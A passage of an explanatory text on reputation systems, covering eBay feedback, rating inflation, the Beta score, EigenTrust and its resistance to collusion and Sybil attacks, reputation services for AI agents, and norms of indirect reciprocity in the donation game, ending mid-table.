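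The average detailed rating then rose from 4.71 to 4.76 stars. Because nearly all sellers were bunched near the top, this was enough to move a seller from roughly the 40th percentile of the old distribution to the 60th. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 stars and the rest by 0.03.

Bad sellers could have raised the average by leaving, but Klein and colleagues followed individual sellers over time and found no increase in the rate at which they left. It seems that the sellers behaved better because complaints had become more likely. Many could probably do so cheaply. In a sample of 470 earlier complaints, 43% mentioned poor communication and 12% slow shipping. (Another 38% said that the item never came, which is harder to put down to carelessness.)

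There is no comparable market without the change, so something else might have raised the ratings, such as the discounts eBay also introduced for high-volume sellers. Klein and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none convincing. General grade inflation would not explain the timing, because the detailed ratings had been almost flat before May 2008. Buyers also did not simply move their complaints from the detailed ratings to the public ones, since the number of detailed ratings per public rating rose slightly.

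The new rule stopped sellers from warning each other about bad buyers. In the 1999 data, sellers had left negative ratings after 1% of sales, most often because the buyer never paid. Buyers could also now threaten sellers with a bad rating without risking one in return. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) quotes an eBay policy that forbids buyers from using such threats to demand extra goods or services, and forbids sellers from requiring a particular rating. To enforce the policy, eBay has to find out what happened between the two traders, which is the kind of work it had avoided by using a simple score.

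### Reading the silence

The 2008 rule removed the risk of a bad rating in return, but unhappy buyers still often left no rating. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that buyers complained to eBay much more often than they left negative ratings.

If unhappy buyers are more likely than happy ones to stay silent, missing ratings are evidence of dissatisfaction. Dellarocas and Wood used this idea in 2008 to estimate how often buyers had been dissatisfied under eBay's old rules. The result, as reported by Bolton and colleagues, was that about 21% of transactions left the buyer at least mildly dissatisfied, far more than the ratings suggested. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about who stays silent.

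Nosko and Tadelis divided each seller's number of positive ratings by the seller's total number of sales, including sales that nobody rated. eBay's published percentage leaves out the unrated sales.

Suppose two sellers, Ana and Ben, each have 60 positive ratings and no others. Both have a score of 60 and a record that is 100% positive. But Ana made 80 sales and Ben made 150, so 20 of Ana's buyers and 90 of Ben's left no rating. Nosko and Tadelis's measure, the share of sales that received a positive rating, is 75% for Ana and 40% for Ben.

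Estimating how many buyers were unhappy requires an assumption about who leaves ratings. If 80% of happy buyers leave a positive rating and unhappy buyers never leave any, 60 positive ratings imply 75 happy buyers. Ana then had 5 unhappy buyers out of 80, or about 6%, and Ben had 75 out of 150, or half.

But Ben's customers may be less inclined to rate. If only 40% of his happy buyers leave ratings, 60 positive ratings imply 150 happy buyers, and he has disappointed nobody. Ana might also get more ratings because she sends reminders. A low figure is therefore a reason to look at a seller more closely, but on its own a poor reason to ban one.

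Nosko and Tadelis ran a field experiment to test whether the measure was useful in practice. For a random group of buyers, eBay changed its search results so that sellers who did well on the measure appeared higher. Those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the usual results. Some of the differences in how often sellers' buyers left no feedback must therefore have reflected differences in service, even if some did not.

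The experiment also used reputation to control access in a different way. eBay used the measure to order the search results, so buyers did not need to see or understand it. Keeping such a measure private also helps because sellers who knew that silence counted against them would have good reason to pester buyers for praise, and eBay would then learn less from buyers' silence.

### Rating inflation

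Some raters are generous because they fear retaliation, and others because they don't want to harm the person they rate. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied this in *Reputation Inflation*, using years of data from an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers. Public ratings rose steadily, and improvements in the work could explain only part of the rise.

The process reinforces itself. A four-star rating does a freelancer no harm when four is the usual rating, but it makes them look worse than the rest once most freelancers have close to five. An employer who knows this and was fairly satisfied gives five stars, which raises the average and makes the next four-star rating more harmful.

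The marketplace also asked employers for private ratings, which freelancers and future employers could not see, and some employers were more critical in these than in public. When the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, the private ratings started to rise as well. Freelancers could not tell which employer had given which private rating, so fear of retaliation probably does not explain the rise. Employers seem to have become more lenient because their ratings could now keep a freelancer from getting work.

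This problem is harder to solve than retaliation, which a platform can address by hiding who gave a rating. Raters would still know that their ratings affect sellers. If the platform reduces that effect, raters may be more candid, but sellers have less reason to behave well. The remaining option is to rely on evidence that nobody gives as a favour, such as refund requests, repeat purchases or a buyer's decision not to leave feedback.

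However, near-uniform praise does not always mean that raters are hiding something. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) examined 184,804 ratings from an anonymous online black market where cheated buyers had no legal recourse, and 97.8% of them were positive. The paper suggests that sellers may have been reliable, or that the site's escrow system kept them honest by holding back payment. But it notes that internet users tend to rate generously and that some deals took place outside escrow, where buyers could not leave feedback. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

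### Fake reviews

Sellers can also arrange fake praise. In eBay's first years any user could rate any other, whether or not they had traded, so friends could inflate a seller's score. From February 2000 eBay accepted ratings only from the buyer and seller in a completed sale. The score also counted each rater only once, so a friend could not keep raising it with repeated ratings.

These rules made false praise more expensive but still possible. Two accomplices could stage a sale for the price of eBay's fee, and a seller could register several accounts. Sellers could also earn real but misleading praise by buying things, since a buyer who pays promptly collects positive ratings without showing any ability to describe or ship goods. Cabral and Hortaçsu found evidence broadly consistent with sellers building up their records this way. Only sellers could receive the detailed ratings introduced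 in 2007, so anyone who checked those ratings could avoid being misled by praise earned as a buyer.

Language models have since made it easy to write thousands of plausible reviews that don't resemble each other, so checking the wording is less useful than it was. Requiring a purchase still works to some extent, because the fees on a sale are the same whether a person or a machine writes the review. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against fake reviews that explicitly covers AI-generated ones. It allows fines for businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews, which adds a penalty that doesn't depend on the seller's reputation.

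## Trust scores in file-sharing networks: the Beta score and EigenTrust

eBay could count ratings because it knew about every sale on its site. In the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, such as Gnutella, no company stood in the middle. A user's program, called a peer, sent a search to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Any peer that had the file could answer, and the searcher downloaded it directly from one of them, so nobody else saw whether the file was real.

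Vandals answered almost any search with decoy files that were corrupt or did not work. One worm spread by copying itself into the Gnutella folder and changing the settings so that other users could download it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed tracking the peers that sent fake files rather than the files, because a malicious peer can produce new fakes without limit.

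That requires a way to turn a peer's history into a score, and a way to decide whose reports about that history to believe.

### The Beta score

Suppose a peer has sent *r* good files and *s* bad ones. The simplest score is the share of good files, *r*/(*r* + *s*), but this gives a perfect 1 after one good file and is undefined for a newcomer. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) derived a better score from probability theory.

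Assume that the peer has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of sending a good file, and that before any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of seeing a particular sequence of *r* good and *s* bad files is *p*^*r* · (1 − *p*)^*s*. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of *p* after this evidence is proportional to the same expression, which makes it a beta distribution. The score is the average value of *p* under that distribution:

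score = ∫ *p*^(*r*+1) (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p*

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The first equals (*r* + 1)! *s*!/(*r* + *s* + 2)! and the second equals *r*! *s*!/(*r* + *s* + 1)!, so most of the terms cancel:

score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula works as if every peer started with one good and one bad file on its record. These two imaginary files strongly affect a newcomer's score but barely change the score of a peer with a long history.

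| Record | Share of good files | Beta score | Standard deviation of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | – | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 80% | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 80% | 81/102 = 0.79 | 0.04 |

The last column shows how much uncertainty the score leaves out. A user who needs a source that is right at least 70% of the time can be fairly confident about the peer with 100 files. The peer with ten files might easily fall below 70%, although its score is only slightly lower.

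Feedback can be partial, so a partly satisfactory download can add 0.5 to both *r* and *s*. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to feedback on more valuable transactions, so that a perfect record on trivial ones counts for less.

### Forgetting old behaviour

The derivation assumes that *p* never changes. To allow for change, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, each time new feedback arrives. With *λ* = 1, old feedback keeps its full weight, and with *λ* = 0, only the latest feedback counts.

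Suppose a peer sends 25 good files and then nothing but bad ones. Its score falls below 0.5 after the 26th bad file with no forgetting, but after the seventh with *λ* = 0.9. However, forgetting also discards evidence about honest peers. At this setting *r* can never exceed 10, so even a peer that has sent thousands of good files and no bad ones cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

With forgetting, the score therefore no longer relies on behaviour being constant, only on it changing slowly compared with the rate of feedback. This assumption fails when, for example, an operator replaces the model behind an AI agent overnight.

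Jøsang and Ismail also assume that the system can verify everyone's identity and that nobody can change theirs. Even then, people can work together to create misleading records. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase went through.

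One defence is to give less weight to feedback from raters with poor reputations. In Jøsang and Ismail's formula, one good rating counts as half a rating if the rater's record is three good outcomes and no bad ones, as 0.29 of a rating if the record is three good and three bad, and as nothing if the rater has no record. If everyone starts without a record, no rating ever counts, so the system must start with some trusted raters.

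### EigenTrust, step by step

EigenTrust, the method of Kamvar and colleagues, also weights each report by the reporter's own standing, and it names the peers that it trusts from the start. It works as follows:

1. Each peer *i* keeps a local score for every peer *j* it has downloaded from. The score is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones.
2. Peer *i* replaces its negative scores with zero and divides each score by the total, so that its scores add up to 1. The result, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the share of peer *i*'s trust that goes to peer *j*.
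3. To judge a peer *k* that it has never dealt with, peer *i* asks the peers it trusts and weights their answers by how much it trusts them. The result is the sum of *c*ᵢⱼ · *c*ⱼₖ over all *j*.
4. Peer *i* then asks the peers that those peers trust, and so on. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same scores, whichever peer it started from.
5. In every round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to a few pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers.

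Written as one rule, the global trust *t*ₖ of peer *k* changes in each round to

*t*ₖ ← (1 − *a*) · (*c*₁ₖ*t*₁ + *c*₂ₖ*t*₂ + … ) + *a* · *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is an equal share of 1 for each pre-trusted peer and zero for the others. (A peer that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.) The final scores form what mathematicians call an eigenvector of the table of trust shares, hence the name.

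Dividing by the total in step 2 gives every peer the same amount of trust to hand out, so a vandal cannot raise a friend's score by reporting a million good downloads. It also loses the difference between a peer that sent only fakes and one that nobody has tried, since both get zero. The scores are relative, so two equally trusted peers may both be excellent or both be mediocre.

The steps are easier to follow with numbers. Take three peers, A, B and C, with these local scores:

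| Downloader | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – | 2 |
| C | 3 | −2 | – |

After normalisation, A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C. B gives half to A and half to C. C gives all its trust to A, because its bad experience with B becomes a zero.

Let A be the only pre-trusted peer, with *a* = 0.2, and start with all the trust at A. In the first round, A passes on 80% of this trust, so B receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and C receives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to A as the pre-trusted peer. The following rounds apply the same rule to the new scores:

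| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Final | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

### Adding two colluders

Now a vandal, X, joins the network and sends C one real file. C's local scores become 3 for A and 1 for X, so C gives X a quarter of its trust. X then brings in an accomplice, Y, which has never sent anyone a real file. X and Y give all their trust to each other.

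| | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before X joins | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 | – | – |
| X alone, trusting nobody | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.04 | – |
| X and Y trust each other | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The same, without pre-trusted peers | 0 | 0 | 0 | X and Y share 1 | |

Collusion more than doubles X's score and gives Y almost half as much trust as C, although the pair supplied only one real file. Without a pre-trusted peer, X and Y would end up with all the trust.

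Kamvar and colleagues describe a walker who moves from peer to peer, choosing each step according to how much the current peer trusts the others. A peer's global score is the share of time the walker spends there. With no pre-trusted peers, the walker eventually goes from C to X and then moves between X and Y for ever. With *a* = 0.2, the walker returns to A on one step in five, on average, which limits how long each stay at X and Y lasts.

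A closed group of colluders ends up with (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that outsiders give it, which is four times for *a* = 0.2. Adding more colluders does not raise this total. A higher *a* lowers it, but makes everyone more dependent on the judgment of the pre-trusted peers. At *a* = 0.5, X and Y would get 3% of the trust between them, while A would get 61%.

A peer that calculated its own score could lie about it, so EigenTrust has several other peers calculate it. It picks them with a mathematical function that nobody can manipulate, and takes a majority vote if their answers differ. Kamvar and colleagues note that a group with more than 40% of the peers could influence these votes.

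### How scores steered downloads

The obvious way to use the scores is to download from the most trusted peer that answers. Kamvar and colleagues tried this with 20 simulated peers, all honest. One peer drew further and further ahead, because each download earned it more trust, which brought it more downloads. It was on course to handle nearly every search it could answer. A different peer pulled ahead in each run, so luck played a large part in which one did.

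They then let peers choose a download source at random, with chances in proportion to trust. The peer that had dominated the downloads now supplied only 8% of them, and the method kept out fake files just as well. They also set a 10% chance of choosing a peer with no trust, because newcomers would otherwise never get to supply a first file and earn trust.

The paper also proposes rewarding trusted peers, for example with faster downloads or better connections. On Gnutella at the time, fewer than 7% of peers supplied more than half the files, and as many as a quarter shared nothing. Rewards would encourage users to share files and to delete any fakes they had downloaded by accident before passing them on. The simulations did not test these rewards, which would have little effect on vandals who want to spread fakes rather than download files. The scores limit vandals by leading fewer peers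 to download from them.

### What the simulations found

The main tests used about 60 ordinary peers, three pre-trusted ones and a varying number of malicious ones. Conditions favoured the malicious peers, which linked to the ten peers with the most connections and so received many of the searches. Honest peers sent a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

In the test of organised collusion, malicious peers always sent fakes and assigned trust only to each other. When they made up 40% of the network and peers chose sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. With EigenTrust, about 10% were fake, many of them sent by honest peers by mistake. Peers kept trying until they got a good copy, so these percentages measure failed download attempts, not failed searches.

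In a network of 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, attackers did best by sending real files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Attackers that send more fakes than that do worse in the long run, because their local scores, which count good downloads minus bad ones, eventually drop to zero.

In another test, malicious peers divided the work. Some acted as spies that sent only real files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices that sent only fakes. For about 500 real uploads, the attackers got roughly 5,000 fake downloads, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker mixed real and fake files. EigenTrust assumes that a peer that sends good files will also give honest opinions of others. The spies break this assumption, and their own uploads don't expose them because the files are all real.

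The method also ignores how much harm a bad file does. One bad download in a hundred may be acceptable for music but not for software. Kamvar and colleagues concede that their method would not stop a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred downloads. The Beta score would not stop this peer either, because it would give the peer a score of 100/102, or 0.98.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pose as independent agents. Kamvar and colleagues discuss such an attack on EigenTrust but did not simulate it. The attacker creates thousands of new peers. Whenever one of them is chosen as a download source through the 10% chance for newcomers, it sends a fake file, disappears and comes back under another name. The attacker loses no reputation because it never had any. Its peers also outnumber honest newcomers so heavily that hardly anyone picks the honest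 ones.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest making new identities harder to obtain, for instance by asking newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer cannot. This suits a network whose users are people, but it would keep honest agents out of a network of software agents, which needs another barrier, such as a fee or a deposit. The same problem affects public registries that record feedback about AI agents on a blockchain.

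In 2005 Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can make fake identities useless. A function is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of trust between agents, so two agents who swapped places in the network would also swap scores. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is symmetric in its basic form, and so is EigenTrust without pre-trusted peers.

Symmetric functions are vulnerable because an attacker can copy the whole network. The attacker creates one fake identity for every agent and has the fakes trust each other in the same pattern as the originals. Every agent then has a twin in an identical position. Since a symmetric function scores agents only by position, the twin of the most trusted agent gets the same score as that agent, and the attacker owns an identity tied for first place. This attack fails only against useless symmetric functions,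 such as one that gives everyone the same score.

Loiseau (2016), in the lecture slides *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that doesn't require the attacker to build a complete copy. For any symmetric function, there are networks in which an attacker can rise in the ranking by adding just one fake identity.

### Giving up symmetry

The solution is to measure trust outwards from selected agents, which in EigenTrust are the pre-trusted peers. A copied network then gains nothing by itself, because no trust flows into it from those agents.

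Dropping symmetry is necessary but not sufficient. In the worked example A was special, and X still more than doubled its score by adding Y, which could have been X's own second identity. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same attack on personalised PageRank, the kind of calculation that EigenTrust performs once it has pre-trusted peers. The attacker adds one fake identity and creates strong links in both directions between it and the original.

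They also recount an argument by Seuken and Parkes that applies even when scores start from a particular agent. Suppose an agent trusts Jo, who has worked for it before, and Jo reports that a newcomer, Kim, has done good work. A useful system should give Kim some credit. But Jo could invent Sam and make the same report about him. The agent sees the same pattern of links in both cases, so it must give Sam whatever it would have given Kim. A system that lets trusted agents vouch for strangers therefore lets them vouch for strangers who don't exist. (The attack is not free, since Jo first had to do some real work.)

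Some functions limit the damage from fake identities more strictly. One treats trust like water flowing through pipes from a chosen starting agent, where each pipe can carry only as much as one agent trusts the next. An agent's score is the largest flow that can reach it. Fake identities behind an attacker receive only what passes through the attacker, so none can score higher than the attacker could alone.

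According to Loiseau, this "max-flow" method stops attackers from raising their scores but not from improving their rank. Suppose a flow of 2 reaches an attacker, who passes it on to a rival. The rival also receives 1 directly, so it scores 3. If the attacker cuts the link, the rival falls to 1 and the attacker, with 2, moves ahead. Stannat and colleagues say that max-flow protects ranks as well, apparently because attackers in their model can add links but not remove them. They point to another weakness: each fake identity can score almost as well as the attacker. If the network serves every identity separately, a thousand moderately trusted fakes can obtain a great deal of service.

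Loiseau lists one method, PathRank, that protects both scores and ranks. It uses only the strongest chain of trust from the starting agent to each other agent. Fake identities come later in the chain than the attacker who created them, so they can't score higher than the attacker. The attacker also can't lower the score of anyone ranked higher, because those agents' strongest chains don't run through the attacker. But PathRank ignores most of the evidence, so an agent with one strong recommendation gets the same score as an agent with that recommendation and fifty others.

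### Cairn: rating tools and data sources

Cairn, the service through which AI agents rate tools and data sources, uses a version of the Beta score. It forgets by the clock instead of by the number of ratings, and halves the weight of old evidence every three days. It also pulls uncertain scores towards 0.5. If *n* is the total weight of the ratings that remain, the confidence is *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3), and the published score is

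*c* · (Beta score) + (1 − *c*) · 0.5

A tool with 8 good and 2 bad ratings from today has a Beta score of 0.75 and a confidence of 10/13, so Cairn publishes 0.69. After three days without new ratings, the record counts as 4 good and 1 bad, and the published score drops to 0.63. A tool with 80 good and 20 bad ratings from today would have a published score of 0.79. A tool can keep a high score only if agents keep using it and rating it well, which suits online services that may break at any time.

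Chard and colleagues tested the formula with simulated agents and averaged the results over 100 runs. For agents that made honest mistakes at a fixed rate, the final scores differed from the true success rates by 0.017 on average. The system flagged 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then gave only wrong answers, and it flagged the rest when the simulation ran for longer. Other agents mostly avoided a flagged agent, but as its bad record faded they began to call it again, until new failures got it flagged again. Letting records fade gives a repaired agent another chance, but it also lets a bad agent do some more harm before each new flag.

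Chard and colleagues also tested cliques whose members gave each other correct answers and top ratings, and gave everyone else wrong answers and zero ratings. When agents chose at random whom to call, the system detected the cliques only while their members were a minority, much the same limit as with slanderers.

Cairn's formula does not weight ratings by the rater's own reputation. This avoids a privileged group of raters, but it makes safety depend on an honest majority, and an attacker can create a dishonest majority by using many fake identities (a Sybil attack). Raters need a key to submit ratings, so protection against this attack depends largely on how hard it is to obtain many keys. The tests varied the number of dishonest agents, but not how hard it was to create more of them.

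### Deliberative Curation: scores that control votes and roles

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines the Beta score with EigenTrust in a system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents propose entries and others review them. An agent's Beta score rises when the group accepts its entries or when its vote matches the final decision, and falls when the opposite happens. EigenTrust then adds the opinions of other agents, starting from a few that administrators have endorsed. A weighted average of the two scores determines the weight of the agent's vote, within a minimum and a maximum.

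The Beta score also limits which roles an agent can hold. Newcomers may propose entries but not review them. Agents with enough experience and a high enough score may review, and only those with an even higher score may challenge an entry the group has already accepted.

Johnson tested the voting rules on 100 simulated agents, which followed simple scripts and did not use language models. Each of the 30 runs had 1,000 proposed entries, half of them good. In the moderate scenario, 40% of the agents were honest and 10% malicious. In the harder one, 25% were honest and 20% malicious. The rest included lazy agents that approved everything, broken ones, and "sycophants" that copied the most reputable voter. The table gives the share of accepted entries that were good:

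| | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full system | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Full system without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full system with visible votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

Reputation weights helped, especially in the hard scenario, where they added almost seven percentage points. But keeping votes secret until everyone had voted added more than eight points in both scenarios. If reviewers can see how a highly reputable agent has voted, some will copy it, and the group loses their independent judgment. This can make the evidence worse even when the agent deserves its reputation.

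Johnson also replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. On notes with at most 15 ratings, the reputation-weighted system agreed with the actual decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse than the simple majority, agreeing 95.0% of the time compared with 98.2%. Weighting opinions by reputation seems to be most useful when there are few of them.

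None of these tests included Sybil attacks. Agents can gain trust by creating extra identities, as X's gain from adding Y shows, although Johnson argues that EigenTrust's trusted starting points prevent this. Johnson is right, however, that the total trust of a group of fakes is limited by the trust it receives from outside. Attackers can also exploit the minimum voting weight, since it applies to every identity. Johnson concedes that an attacker with enough identities could outweigh the most trusted agents, and recommends registration costs and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

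### When trusted agents decide who is trusted

Johnson's system rates agents' votes by whether they agreed with the outcome, but the votes of trusted agents largely determine that outcome. Suppose three trusted agents, each with 8 good and 2 bad marks, vote to accept a false entry, and four agents, each with 4 good and 4 bad marks, correctly vote against it. If votes are weighted in proportion to Beta scores, the trusted agents win by 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 to 4 × 0.5 = 2.

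The system then gives a good mark to the three winners, who were wrong, and a bad mark to the four losers, who were right. If the same agents disagree again, the established group wins by 2.31 to 1.82. Each such mistake makes the next one harder to prevent, and the scores look more reliable because they predict the outcome better each time.

Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the system is circular. It shows that honest agents will gain influence if they already hold most of the voting weight, but not that they would reach that majority if they started without it. A small group of malicious agents with high enough scores could stop them from reaching it.

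The design corrects mistakes through challenges, which only highly trusted agents may bring. New reviewers decide each challenge, and if they overturn an accepted entry, everyone who approved it loses a lot of reputation. However, the same scoring system weights the reviewers' votes, so a dominant group could block most corrections.

EigenTrust has a similar weakness in its starting point, the set of pre-trusted peers. Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of these peers must belong to a group of colluders, and suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers. A smaller set is less likely to include a bad peer, but gives a bad peer more influence if it does include one.

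File-sharing peers have some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. A user who opens a file can usually tell whether it is real, and a peer that sends fakes will lose that user's trust however many other peers vouch for it. For this reason, Kamvar and colleagues suggest that users combine the global scores with their own experience. An agent that gets a wrong figure from a tool can sometimes discover the error in the same way. But for an entry in a knowledge base, the vote may be the only test anyone carries out. Checking a random sample of accepted entries against outside sources would remove the circular dependence between votes and reviewers' scores, if the scores were based on the results of those checks and not on the votes.

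## Rules for judging others in the donation game

Sending a fake file is clearly bad, but refusing to help is harder to judge. The person refusing may be selfish, or may be turning away someone who never helps anyone. Researchers study such cases with the donation game, which reduces an interaction to a single choice of whether to help.

In each round, two agents are paired at random and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The two are unlikely to meet again, so the donor can't expect the recipient to repay the help. But other agents may learn what the donor did and help the donor later because of it. This is called indirect reciprocity.

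Suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 3, and each agent is the donor once and the recipient once. If everyone helps, each earns 2. An agent who refuses while the others help earns 3, but if everyone refuses, each earns 0.

### How much donors need to know

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* that cooperation can last only if the probability *q* that a donor knows the recipient's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*.

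A simplified derivation starts from a population of discriminators, who refuse anyone they know to be a defector and help everyone else, including strangers. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays *c* and receives *b*. A defector pays nothing and gets help only from donors who don't know its record, so it receives (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Discriminators do better if

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*

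which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than a third of the time. If *q* is 0.5, a defector earns 1.5 and a discriminator 2. If *q* is 0.2, the defector earns 2.4 and comes out ahead.

This is another form of the deterrence inequality from the first section. The gain from cheating is *c*, the lost business is *b*, and *q* replaces *d* · *j* · *x*. Nowak and Sigmund compare it to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*.

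The derivation is slightly too favourable to cooperation, because a defector has a clean record until its first refusal. A defector that plays only twice is punished only if it is the donor first and the recipient second, which happens a quarter of the time.

### Why image scoring undermines itself

In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a donor's score rises by one each time it helps and falls by one each time it refuses, a rule called image scoring. Each player has its own threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with random thresholds, let the more successful ones leave more offspring, and set *b* to 1 and *c* to 0.1. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone with a score of at least zero, although players averaged only 2.5 interactions per lifetime.

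When offspring occasionally adopted a random new threshold, the population cycled endlessly. Discriminators drove out defectors, and then players who helped everyone spread among the discriminators. Defectors could then return by exploiting these unconditional helpers. Cooperation was more stable when defectors tried to invade more often, apparently because they kept the number of unconditional helpers down.

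Another flaw of image scoring is that players have no incentive to refuse help to defectors, because refusing lowers their own score (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*).

Suppose that the score is either "good" or "bad" and depends on the latest act. A donor who refuses a known defector saves 1, but with probability *q* the next donor learns of the refusal and withholds help worth 3. If *q* is 0.5, the donor who refuses loses 1.5 on average, which is more than the 1 saved, so the donor should help the defector. In general, refusing a defector is better only if *q* is less than *c*/*b*, and then reputation is too weak to sustain cooperation.

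### One refusal, several verdicts

The remedy is to judge a refusal by the reputation of the person refused. Suppose Ida has a good reputation and refuses to help Max, who has a bad one. Under image scoring, Ida's reputation becomes bad. Under a norm called standing, she stays good, because a good donor becomes bad only by refusing to help someone good. Under stern judging she also stays good, but she would have become bad by helping Max.

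The table shows the donor's new reputation under four norms that do not depend on the donor's previous reputation. "Simple standing" is the version of standing with this property.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
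| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The full standing norm is stricter than simple standing with donors who are already bad. If Ida were bad, refusing to help Max would restore her good reputation under simple standing, but under full standing she would have to help someone to restore it.

Observers also need to use the same norm. If half the population follows image scoring and the other half stern judging, Ida cannot keep a good reputation with everyone. Image scorers will think badly of her if she refuses to help Max, and stern judges will think badly of her if she helps him. Her reputation then depends on who judges her, and future donors learn little from it about whether she cooperates.

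### The leading eight

*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) recounts how Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically in the 2000s for norms that sustain cooperation. A strategy specifies whether a donor helps in each of four cases, since donor and recipient can each be good or bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. A norm assigns a verdict to helping and to refusing in each case, so there are eight verdicts and 2⁸ = 256 norms. Of the 4,096 combinations of a strategy and a norm, only eight, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation high and let no other strategy invade.

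The eight norms share five verdicts. Any donor, good or bad, earns a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad reputation by refusing one, which accounts for four. The fifth is that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The norms differ only on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and on a bad donor who helps or refuses one. Image scoring is not one of the eight because it gives a good donor a bad reputation for refusing a bad recipient.

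These norms require more information than image scoring, which uses only the donor's act. For simple standing and stern judging, the observer must also know the recipient's reputation at the time. The other six norms require the donor's previous reputation too. A count of how often an agent has helped is therefore not enough, and wrongly giving one agent a bad reputation can distort how observers judge everyone who later deals with it.

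Peña and colleagues extended the search to norms that also depend on what the other player did, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. They tested these in three kinds of game in which both players choose at once: prisoner's dilemmas; stag hunts, where each player does best by matching the other's choice; and snowdrift games, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

A group of 1,024 combinations was both stable and cooperative. In each, a good player helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and observers give a good reputation to exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes. Peña and colleagues call such a norm "consistent". It directs cooperation to those who follow the strategy.

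Only two of the leading eight, including stern judging, meet this standard. Simple standing and full standing do not, because observers using these rules also approve of players who help bad partners. In some stag hunts, this approval lets unconditional cooperators invade. Stern judging has trouble in some snowdrift games, where two players with bad reputations do better by helping each other than by refusing.

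The other consistent norm adds that a player in bad standing should make amends by helping anyone, good or bad. It is the only one of the leading eight that Peña and colleagues proved stable in every game they considered. They assumed that players always act as they intend, that observers hardly ever assign the wrong reputation, and that everyone shares the same opinion of each player.

### When observers disagree

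The last assumption is common in this literature. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) also makes it, but calls it "a strong idealization". If each observer keeps a private list of who is good, a single mistake can spread.

Suppose Nora and Omar both use stern judging and start by thinking well of everyone. Then they watch three events:

| Event | Nora's verdict | Omar's verdict |
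|---|---|---|
| Pia helps Quinn, but Omar thinks she refused | Pia is good | Pia is bad |
| Rosa helps Pia | Rosa is good | Rosa is bad |
| Sam refuses Rosa | Sam is bad | Sam is good |

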